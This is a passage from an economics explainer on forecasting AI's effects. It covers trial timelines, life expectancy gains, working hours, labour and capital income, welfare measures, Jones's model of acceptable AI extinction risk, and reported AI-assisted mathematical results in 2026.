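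The FDA is also trying to shorten its reviews. In December 2025 it approved an antibiotic, the first approval under a pilot programme of priority vouchers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity*. In the 12-year example, though, even an instant review would save only a year.

Halving trial time would save three years and might also raise the yearly flow. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a therapy to market a year sooner raises private research investment by 7 to 23 percent. If that held for each of the three years, the increases would compound to between 23 and 86 percent.

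A forecaster should therefore set trial length disease by disease. One or two years is plausible for infections and skin diseases, where doctors can tell within weeks whether patients are improving. Proving that a treatment prevents Alzheimer's or slows ageing will take much longer unless researchers find surrogate measurements that regulators trust.

### From cures to years of life

The next step is to turn new treatments into longer lives. Above about age 30, a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore makes each adult's risk equal to that of someone eight years younger today, and life expectancy rises by roughly eight years. In general,

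years gained = 8 × log₂(1 / share of deaths that remain)

| Fall in death rates at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99.9% | 80 |

Cancer causes about a fifth of US deaths, so curing all of it would add between two and a half and three years to life expectancy. The gain is not larger because most people who die of cancer are old, and an 80-year-old cured of cancer still has an 80-year-old's heart and brain. Cancer also causes a larger share of deaths in middle age than in very old age, which pushes the figure towards three years. Curing cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's together would remove about 45 percent of US deaths and add about seven years.

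Each successive cure adds more to life expectancy than the one before. Suppose five causes each account for a fifth of deaths at every age. Curing one adds 2.6 years, a second adds 3.3, a third 4.7 and a fourth 8. Bottlenecks in research are similar, in that the last few tasks matter most. A common error is to calculate the gain from each cure separately and add the results, which gives 10.3 years for four cures instead of 18.6.

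### Could life expectancy double?

Life expectancy in the United States is about 79 years. Doubling it would require halving the death rate at every age about ten times, to about a thousandth of today's level. A 100-year-old would then be as safe as a 20-year-old is today. Most deaths at 20 come from accidents, suicide and violence, which medicine alone can't prevent.

Amodei regards a doubling of life expectancy as "on trend", because it rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He notes that most of that gain came from saving children, but he doesn't treat this as a serious obstacle. Arithmetically, it's a large one, because preventing a death at age one adds more than 70 years of life, while preventing one at age 80 adds fewer than ten. Rich countries have already saved nearly all the children they can.

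The trend in adult deaths gives a much smaller number. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. If deaths from every cause fell at that rate, life expectancy would rise by 2.3 years per decade, so the 50 to 100 years of progress in the "compressed 21st century" would add between 12 and 23 years. Life expectancy would reach about 100 rather than 150. Even his forecast of a 95 percent fall in cancer deaths goes beyond the trend, because at 2 percent a year that fall would take almost 150 years.

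Reaching 150 would therefore require medicine to slow ageing itself, so that the risk of death takes longer to double. Suppose half of 30-year-olds in a population live past 84. If they aged at half speed from 30, with risk doubling every 16 years, half would live past about 122. Raising that age to 150 would require risk to double only about every 23 years, about a third of today's speed. Amodei cites drugs that extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 percent. Even if these drugs extended human lives by the same proportion, life expectancy would reach only 99 to 119.

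Demographers have argued for decades about limits to life expectancy. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to exceed about 85 without a breakthrough against ageing. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel replied in 2002 that populations had repeatedly passed the ceilings experts proposed. The highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. They considered radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine markedly slows ageing.

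That condition is close to Amodei's own view, so the disagreement is mainly about whether AI can slow ageing and how soon anyone could tell. Past trends don't show whether this is possible, because no treatment has clearly slowed human ageing. Proving that one does would require following many people for decades. Amodei accepts that researchers would first need reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let them run short trials. Until such markers exist, doubled lifespans belong in a speculative case rather than a central projection.

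### Years of life to put in a projection

Most projections require only estimates of how much faster death rates will fall and when the change will begin. The table assumes a baseline fall of 2 percent a year, which by itself adds 4.6 years of life expectancy over two decades. It shows the extra years gained by then if AI speeds up the fall once the first new treatments have passed through trials.

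| Medical progress becomes | Extra years, if treatments take 7.5 years to arrive | Extra years, if they take 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 times as fast | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 times as fast | 26 | 37 |

A doubling is the best-supported choice for a central case, because it is close to what the Phase 1 results would imply if they held up. It already assumes more progress than AI has shown, since Phase 2 results have barely improved. Tenfold progress would require far better targets and many more trials, and the gains in the last row also assume that the easiest improvements don't run out. A forecaster can defend using 2.9 extra years, which can be given a money value later in the projection.

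### Longer lives and the cost of care

Amodei expects better health to ease the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people, because the ratio of workers to retired people would change drastically. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a Korea Times column from Oxford, argues the reverse. Better treatment of chronic diseases such as diabetes would lengthen lives while progress on dementia lags far behind, so more workers and public money would have to shift from more productive work to care for the old.

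Which of them is right depends on the order in which cures arrive. The risk of developing dementia doubles roughly every five years after 65, so a 93-year-old's yearly risk is about three times that of an 85-year-old. If medicine added eight years of life by preventing heart attacks and cancer but did nothing about dementia, many of the added years would need expensive care. Treatments that slowed ageing would also delay dementia, so most of those eight years could be healthy.

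Pensions depend on retirement age as well as health. A person who works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85 has two years of work for each year of retirement. If that person lived to 93 and still retired at 65, the ratio would fall to 1.4. Retiring at about 70 would restore the ratio and still leave about three more years of retirement than before. More than half of the extra eight years would then be spent working, so a projection that counts all eight as free time assumes that someone else will pay for them.

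## Working out how much of the gain would become leisure

People can gain free time by living longer or by working fewer hours. The growth projections so far mostly hold working hours fixed. To include leisure, a forecaster needs a rule that links hours to income, and has to check who receives the income.

### Two forces on working hours

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour for a 38-hour week, and her pay doubles. An hour off now costs her $60 instead of $30, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But she also earns $2,280 a week instead of $1,140, so she can afford more, including time off, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). Economists can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, so they look at how working hours changed as people got richer.

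In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2016), Boppart and Krusell found that yearly hours worked per person in 25 countries fell by about 0.46 percent a year between 1870 and 1998. At that rate, hours halve in about 150 years. They conclude that the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect.

In the United States, weekly hours per worker have fallen by about 0.3 percent a year since 1830 and by 0.2 percent a year since 1970. Hours per working-age adult have been roughly flat since 1950 because a larger share of adults took jobs, which makes the country look like an exception. Longer schooling explains little of the fall in hours per person, since time in class and studying rose by less than two hours a week per person over the twentieth century.

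Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, report that adults in poor countries work substantially more than adults in rich ones, at all ages and levels of education. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, they attribute most of the difference to the income effect and much less to taxes. But they also find that in the richest countries, well-paid people work at least as long as badly paid people. A rule based on national averages may therefore overstate how much time off people would take at very high pay.

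If hours fall by 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year while income grows by 2 percent, each 1 percent rise in income goes with a 0.15 to 0.25 percent fall in hours. A value of 0.2 is a reasonable central choice, and 0.1, which is closer to the recent US record, is a sensible low case.

### From income to hours

With a response of 0.2, the rule for a 38-hour week is

weekly hours = 38 × (income compared with today)^(−0.2)

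Fourfold income gives 38 × 0.76, or about 29 hours, which is a little under four working days.

| Income compared with today | Hours, response of 0.1 | Hours, response of 0.2 | Hours, response of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| 4 times | 33 | 29 | 27 |
| 10 times | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| 100 times | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Income needed for a 15-hour week | 11,000 times | 104 times | 41 times |

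People could also take the extra leisure as a shorter career, working 38 hours a week for 30 years instead of 29 hours a week for 40 years. A projection that assumes people retire later to pay for longer lives can't also assume shorter careers.

The 15-hour week comes from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought people would by then have met their basic needs and prefer to spend their energy on other things, although he allowed that the desire to outdo others might never be satisfied. He suggested three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, partly to share out the little work that remained.

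Keynes's income forecast was good: US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1930, or nearly sevenfold. His forecast for hours was, in Boppart and Krusell's judgement, right about the direction and wildly wrong about the size. If hours fall 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, even an eightfold rise in income cuts a 48-hour week only to 32 hours. Cutting it to 15 would have taken a response of about 0.56, more than twice the top of the historical range. With a response of 0.2, a 15-hour week is about 235 years away at 2 percent growth and 33 years away at 15 percent.

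Another explanation, from Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That probably explains part of the forecast's error, because people whose pay barely rises have little reason to work less. But in the richest countries, the well-off don't work shorter hours than everyone else, despite their gains.

A common error is to count the same gain as both income and leisure. If AI makes each hour of work four times as productive and people respond as they have in the past, the work week falls to about 30 hours and income rises 3.2-fold. A forecast that combines the shorter week with fourfold income makes this error, which can be spotted by checking whether the GDP figure changes when hours do.

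### Better leisure and cheaper goods

AI might also change how much people value time off. *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023) models technology as both raising wages and supplying new goods that people enjoy in their free time. Better games, films or travel would then make people want to work less even if their pay stayed the same.

A formula from the family that Boppart and Krusell discuss can put a number on this. With values chosen to match a response of 0.2, it is

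hours = √(pay / (v × income^1.6))

where every quantity is relative to today and v is how much people value an extra hour off. Higher pay raises hours, and higher income lowers them. If AI doubled v and left hourly pay unchanged, a 38-hour week would shrink to about 31 hours. But television and the internet also improved leisure, and US hours per adult stayed flat while they spread. AI could make jobs more pleasant as well, so a forecaster should treat this effect as a possible extra and leave it out of the central case.

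Cheaper goods work differently because real income already includes the gain from them. Suppose a family spends half its money on things that AI makes free, and the other half on housing and care, whose prices don't change. It could keep its old standard of living by working 19 hours a week, but most families would probably buy more housing and care instead. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5, the family's real hourly pay rises fourfold, and the historical rule gives a 30-hour week. Forecasts of very short weeks often use the 19-hour calculation, which assumes that people want nothing more than they have now.

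### Chosen leisure and lost work

All these results depend on the extra income reaching the people who would work less. Suppose average income rises fourfold, but one person in ten receives the whole gain and becomes 31 times as rich. Under the 0.2 rule, that person works 19 hours, the other nine still work 38, and the average week is 36 hours, compared with 29 if everyone's income had risen fourfold.

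The scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues show how uneven the gains could be. In their model, the jobs that AI affects are "cognitive" ones, such as office and sales work.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
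| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3% | +19% | +81% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly the whole gain. Electricians and carers do well because their work becomes scarce, though that depends on the model's assumption that robots don't take over their jobs.

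The average hours in this scenario are misleading. If everyone shared the 32 percent rise in output, the historical rule would predict a week about two hours shorter. In the model, total hours fall by the equivalent of about three hours a week per worker, but this is because people who want jobs can't find them, not because anyone chooses to work less. Most people who still have jobs work as long as before.

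The most common error is to count unemployment as leisure, along with the free time people choose. A forecast probably contains this error if it reports a fall in average hours without stating how many people have no job or what income those people have. In practice, people without a job should be counted as unemployed if they would take one at the going wage.

How the loss divides between pay and jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, pay in cognitive jobs would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The model also assumes, optimistically, that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one.

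The gains are large enough to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Compensation is harder if AI replaces many workers without being much better than they are. In one such case, GDP is 7 percent higher, but labour income falls so far that compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

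### Pay when machines can do every job

The scenarios stop in 2030, when people still do most work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages in the long run if computers can do every kind of work. He argues that wages don't fall to zero, because computing is scarce too. If the computing that could replace a nurse would earn $40 an hour in its best other use, a hospital gains by employing her at any wage below $40. It would not pay her more than that, however rich the economy becomes.

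Total output is then the sum of what computers and people produce, and wages stay constant as the economy grows. If computers can do 9 times as much work as all people together, labour receives at most 10 percent of income. If they can do 99 times as much, it receives at most 1 percent.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Otherwise some of them could set up a computer-free zone, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This argument is weaker than it seems, because it compares the future with an economy that has no computing, while today's wages already benefit from computers. The zone would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both, as Restrepo acknowledges. Particular workers could also lose a lot even if total wages rose.

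Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers will gain. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and they worry that owners of AI companies could become politically powerful enough to change how the economy pays people.

Several economists expect people to keep a larger role for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks may need so much more computing than thinking tasks that people keep doing them for decades, which would preserve a positive labour share. Thompson and colleagues add that some work, such as sport, has value only because a person does it. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a Bank of England lecture, Korinek (2026) includes religious practice and the oversight of AI among such lasting roles. He separates these from temporary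 roles that depend on trust, law or unwritten knowledge. The lasting jobs could support high wages if people spend much of their new wealth on them. Restrepo would reply that a machine good enough to replace the worker still limits the price of the work.

Flat wages would also change the hours rule. Historically, income rose because pay rose, so an hour off cost more in lost pay each year. If the extra income came from dividends instead, an hour off would cost no more than it does now. Under the formula above, quadrupling income with unchanged pay would cut a 38-hour week to about 12 hours, and a 15-hour week would need only about 3.2 times today's income.

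The formula probably exaggerates how much of the gain would become leisure. It implies that people cut their earnings by about 44 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. In a study of Swedish lottery winners, David Cesarini and colleagues estimated a lifetime response of only 4 to 17 cents. At 17 cents, people whose income quadruples would work about 29 hours a week, so the choice of formula matters more here than any forecast of growth. People who own no capital have no gain to take as leisure, because neither their pay nor their income has risen.

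### Ways to share the income from capital

If most income goes to capital, the number of people who can afford to work less depends on who owns or taxes that capital. Economists have proposed several ways to spread the income.

| Method | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income, the same cash payment to everyone | It reaches people who have neither a job nor savings | It costs far more than compensating only those who lose, and voters can cut it |
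| Universal basic capital, a share of companies or funds for everyone | Payments rise with profits, without a new vote each year | Someone has to pay for the shares, and people may sell them |
| Public ownership of computing | The public receives the income directly, as it can from land | The government would control an industry on which everyone depends |
| Subsidies for work | People keep a routine and a role | The subsidy pays for work that machines could do more cheaply |
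| Steering AI towards tools that help workers | Pay rises, so fewer people need transfers | It achieves less as labour's role in the economy shrinks |

A basic income worth a fifth of GDP per person costs a fifth of GDP. In the extreme scenario, taxing the entire gain from AI would fund a basic income of about 24 percent of GDP per person, but it would leave nothing to reward the investment that produced the gain.

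Such payments need a source of revenue other than wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxes on consumption at first, because these reach the owners of capital when they spend and don't discourage saving. They also distort decisions about work less once few people work. However, a billionaire who reinvests almost everything pays almost nothing. Taxes on rents, such as income from land or monopoly profits, don't discourage useful investment either, but it is hard to tell a rent from the normal reward for taking a risk.

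If AI companies eventually reinvest most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood see no alternative to taxing capital itself. If capital would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed, a yearly tax of 4 percent cuts its growth to about 15 percent, and a tax of 11 percent cuts it to about 7 percent. The higher tax gives people nearly three times as much at first, but after about 13 years the lower one gives them more. Each rate is optimal in their model under a different assumption about how willing people are to wait.

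Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about taxing capital, since most governments already do it. He argues that such taxes also make people see the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the growth they prevent. But he doubts that people could tax AI at all if they no longer controlled it. Korinek adds that the problem is hardest between countries, because a government can't easily tax AI companies based elsewhere.

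Weinzierl disagrees mainly about basic income. He suspects it would do little to help a society adjust to a world where most people don't work, and would rather subsidise work, including meaningful tasks that nobody pays for today. His proposal matters for the hours forecast because a subsidy increases the income people give up when they take an hour off, while a basic income doesn't.

### Do people do well without work?

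Weinzierl's doubt rests on intuition, but studies of people who lose their jobs mostly find that they fare badly. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books, and the men walked more slowly and lost track of their days. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that long-serving American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were 50 to 100 percent more likely to die in the following year than would otherwise be expected.

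These people lost income and security as well as work, so the studies can't show the effect of losing work alone. A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb comes closer to isolating that effect. Long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their daily lives changed little. Retirement raised satisfaction much less among people who had been working. The most likely explanation is that unemployment hurts partly because others expect people of that age to work. If so, joblessness might do less harm in a society where few people had jobs. But the retirees could look back on a career, so the finding may not apply to people who have never worked.

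Economists and philosophers disagree about what would be lost if people stopped working. Restrepo thinks work gave people the sense that others needed them, and that in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) replies in effect that this confuses human worth with market demand for labour, since friendship, parenting and art stay valuable even if nobody pays for them. Keynes looked forward to the age of leisure but also dreaded it, because he thought the rich of his day had made such poor use of their leisure.

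Both positions fit Charles Jones's example of chess, which is more popular than ever although a phone can beat the world champion. People enjoy doing things that machines do better. But most chess players have another source of income and something else to do during the week, so chess is weak evidence about people who have neither.

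## Adding up output, health and leisure

A projection may include a larger economy, longer lives and a shorter working week. GDP measures only the first of these gains, and only partly. To add them up, a forecaster has to express all three in the same unit.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for, so a free AI service adds almost nothing to it, however useful the service is. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US adults how much they would have to be paid to go without AI chatbots for a month. The average answer in March 2026 was $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Nguyen, one of the team, put the total at $183 billion in July, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP. The median answer in March was $11.40, so the total depends heavily on the few users who gave high answers.

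Better surveys could fill such gaps, but they can't fix a problem that Trammell (2026) describes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending. A good that becomes very cheap therefore gets less weight in the average, as has happened with computers.

His example is an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows by 1 percent a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Eventually GDP is lower than if nobody had invented the string quartet, although people have just as much food and can also hear music.

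GDP is a good guide to which countries are better off today, but a worse guide to which future would be better. AI that invents many new services could leave people better off than AI that only makes existing goods cheaper, even if it produces slower measured growth.

### Counting health and leisure as consumption

The standard method for combining output, health and leisure comes from *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010). Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live a whole life in one country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or when they will die. They then ask how much US consumption would have to change to make a life in the United States as attractive as a life elsewhere.

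France's combined welfare is 92 percent of the US level, although its consumption per person was 60 percent as high. French people lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had less inequality. Each difference added roughly 10 percentage points.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

ln(total gain) = ln(consumption gain) + percentage gain in life expectancy × value of a life-year + gain from leisure − ½ × rise in the variance of log consumption

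The value of a life-year is the number of years' consumption people would give up for one more year of life. The central health estimate was 2.9 extra years, or 3.7 percent of today's 79-year life expectancy. If a life-year is worth five years' consumption, multiplying 3.7 percent by five gives a gain of 0.18 in log consumption, which is equivalent to a 20 percent rise in consumption.

Leisure counts for less. The historical rule predicts that the working week falls from 38 to 33 hours when income doubles, which is worth about 4 percent of consumption under Jones and Klenow's settings. But their method counts all time not spent working as leisure, so a forecaster has to exclude involuntary unemployment first.

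Inequality can matter more than either. If average income quadruples but one person in ten receives the whole gain, someone who doesn't know which of the ten they will be should value this as much as a 41 percent rise for everybody.

The index also ignores illness that doesn't kill, the environment, public safety and political freedom. In an appendix, Jones and Klenow add that the index captures periods of transition poorly, because it assumes that one year's death rates and working hours will last. This problem would arise during a rapid spread of AI.

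### Why richer people value longer life more

As people get richer, extra purchases matter less to them, but another year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Hall and Jones's 2007 paper, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, uses this to explain why health's share of US spending rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. It projects that the optimal share would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

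As consumption grows, a life-year becomes worth more, by an amount that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines. Let c be the ratio of consumption to today's level, and suppose that a life-year is now worth five years of today's consumption.

- If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to consumption, a life-year is worth 5 + ln(c) years' consumption.
- If it falls with the square of consumption, a life-year is worth 6c − 1 years' consumption.

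After a fourfold rise in consumption, a life-year is worth 6.4 times annual consumption under the first formula and 23 times under the second. If people consume $40,000 a year today, the value of a life-year rises from $200,000 to about $1 million under the first formula and $3.7 million under the second.

The second formula also caps the value of consumption. Quadrupling consumption is worth about as much as 12 extra years of life, and raising it without limit is worth only about 16 years.

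The evidence favours the smaller figure. The 6.4 figure implies that the dollar value of life rises by about 1.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, and the 23 figure implies about 2.1 percent. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) reports that surveys of studies suggest 0.7 to 1.5 percent. One well-known estimate is lower, at 0.5 to 0.6 percent. At 0.6 percent, a life-year would be worth 2.9 years' consumption after the fourfold rise.

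The starting value of five is uncertain too. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* that estimates vary so widely across studies that quoting the median falsely suggests a consensus.

### A total for the projection

The next table adds up the gains 20 years from now, relative to a world without AI. It uses the first formula, the 2.9 extra years and the historical rule for working hours, and assumes that everyone shares the gains equally. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and life expectancy would reach 83.6 years.

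| Gain from AI | Strong growth | Disappointing growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | × 1.50 | × 1.10 |
| Longer life | × 1.22 | × 1.21 |
| Shorter working week | × 1.02 | × 1.01 |
| Total, as extra consumption | × 1.87 | × 1.34 |

Longer life accounts for about a third of the gain if growth is strong and about two thirds if growth is disappointing. Under the second formula, these shares would be about 45 and 75 percent. Better health can therefore make up most of the benefit even if AI barely raises GDP, as long as the treatments arrive.

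These shares are probably somewhat high. They are calculated as if a year at the end of life were as valuable and as healthy as a year now. Medical care can also enter the total twice, once as consumption and again as the longer life it produces. A forecast probably contains this error if it adds the value of extra life-years to GDP without subtracting the extra health spending.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* objects that income, output, consumer benefit and the chance of survival are not interchangeable measures of value. This is a good reason to publish the separate rows as well as the total, because readers who reject the exchange rate used to add them up can still use the rows.

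### Tracking well-being through the value of life

Trammell and Jones propose a measure that starts from the value of a statistical life and doesn't need a list of everything people enjoy. Economists often infer this value from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If each worker needs $1,000 more a year to accept one extra death a year per 10,000 workers, a statistical life is worth $10 million.

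That value can rise because life gets better or because an extra dollar matters less. Interest rates help to separate the two, because people who expect a dollar to matter less later want more interest before they will save it. This gives

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

where the discount rate is how much less people care about each later year. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the sum is 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, which makes lifetime well-being about seven times as high. A second data series gives about five times, while the usual method, based on consumption alone, gives about two.

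An error of one percentage point in any input changes the result by one point a year. Trammell and Jones calculate that if the right interest rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even their main estimate implies a fall of about a fifth since 1980, which is hard to believe because Americans became richer and lived longer over that period. The 1980 and 2024 values of life come from different methods, and Trammell doubts in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that we can learn much from comparing them. People may also have come to fear death more for other reasons, such as weaker belief in heaven.

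The measure is therefore too noisy to detect a gain from AI within a few years. It does suggest that new products have kept extra spending valuable. If so, growth matters more, and health relatively less, than the second formula implies.

### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

All these totals assume that nothing goes badly wrong. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones considers AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk that a society should accept, valuing a year of life at six times annual consumption.

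Suppose the value of extra spending falls with the square of consumption. On the model's scale, the total discounted well-being of everyone, now and in the future, is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The gamble breaks even at a risk of 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The gain is small because today's well-being is already six sevenths of the maximum, and ordinary growth would eventually supply most of the rest. Even immediate infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent.

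The value of longer life isn't limited by this ceiling, so the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent if AI also halves death rates. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that a person can die of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters.

The model gives people the same risk of death at every age, so halving that risk doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In reality, halving death rates would add about eight years, or 10 percent. In the middle column, Jones's formula uses this smaller gain.

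| Value of an extra dollar falls | Growth only | Growth and 10% longer life | Growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to consumption | 35% | 39% | 57% |
| With its square | 4.9% | 9% | 29% |
| With its cube | 1.9% | 6% | 26.5% |

Jones's high figures for cautious societies therefore depend on AI slowing ageing, the least certain of the health forecasts, and on 10 percent annual growth forever. If growth is 4.7 percent a year and health does not improve, the three acceptable risks fall to 16, 3 and 1.2 percent.

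Jones presents these percentages to illustrate how the answer changes with the assumptions. None of them is an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and people often mistakenly quote one as the risk that economics recommends.

### Who bears the risk, and how future people count

The model has a single planner who weighs everyone's interests and decides for them. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, a blog post that extends it, calls the assumption of a collective decision "a big if". In practice, companies make many of the decisions, and Jones points out in a 2025 lecture that AI laboratories don't take account of the risks they impose on everyone else. He values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year on safety, though this doesn't account for how well the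 spending would work.

People would also disagree about the gamble. Under the square rule, if a life-year is worth six years' consumption to the average person, someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would accept more risk for growth. Richer people would accept less, and in an earlier model Jones found that safety eventually outweighs growth as a society gets richer. But for the planner's decision, Jones assumes that everyone shares the gains. In the extreme scenario for 2030, workers as a group gain almost nothing, so growth gives them little reason to accept any risk.

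The hardest part is deciding how much weight to give future people. In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is far worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only growth. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because a vast number of future people benefit from longer lives.

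That last result assumes the choice is now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting until AI is safer may be better, and a 2025 correction to *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which adds pauses to his model, finds that some pause is optimal in certain cases. In Jones's formula, under the square rule with doubled lifespans, a ten-year delay reduces total well-being by about 6 percent. If the delay removed the danger, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above 6 percent, even though the now-or-never version favors going ahead at risks of up to 29 percent.

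## Checking whether AI has sped up research

The projections of output, health and leisure all assume that AI speeds up research. AI systems now do enough research for forecasters to check whether the speedup has started, and whether the fields that consist mostly of thinking are ahead, as the task model predicts.

### What to measure

The best measure is research productivity, a field's progress divided by its research input, which Bloom and colleagues calculated for chips and crops. AI makes the input harder to count because the input now includes the computing that AI uses. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of AI computing a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million. If a researcher otherwise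 costs $1 million a year, research input has risen by 15 percent for the median researcher and has nearly tripled for one using $7,000 a day, who would have to produce nearly three times as much to keep research productivity constant.

Faster progress raises growth even when it takes more research input. But a forecaster who leaves out the extra input will conclude that AI has made ideas easier to find when a company has only spent more on finding them. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring progress relative to input, because they show what an AI can do on a test, not what a field has achieved with it. Paper counts are no better, because AI makes papers quicker to write whether or not they contain more ideas.

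### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community confirmed it the next day. Earlier that year, OpenAI settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

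Experts had not expected this pace. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems by the end of the year.

The exponent of matrix multiplication gives a rough measure of progress over time. It describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, so a lower exponent means less work. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, about 30 times the reduction of those 34 years. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. But one large improvement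 doesn't establish a rate of progress, and Volker Strassen cut the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 without any AI.

People still contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments, overtaking him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved*, compares the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". People also had to check that the Lean statement meant the same as Riemann's.

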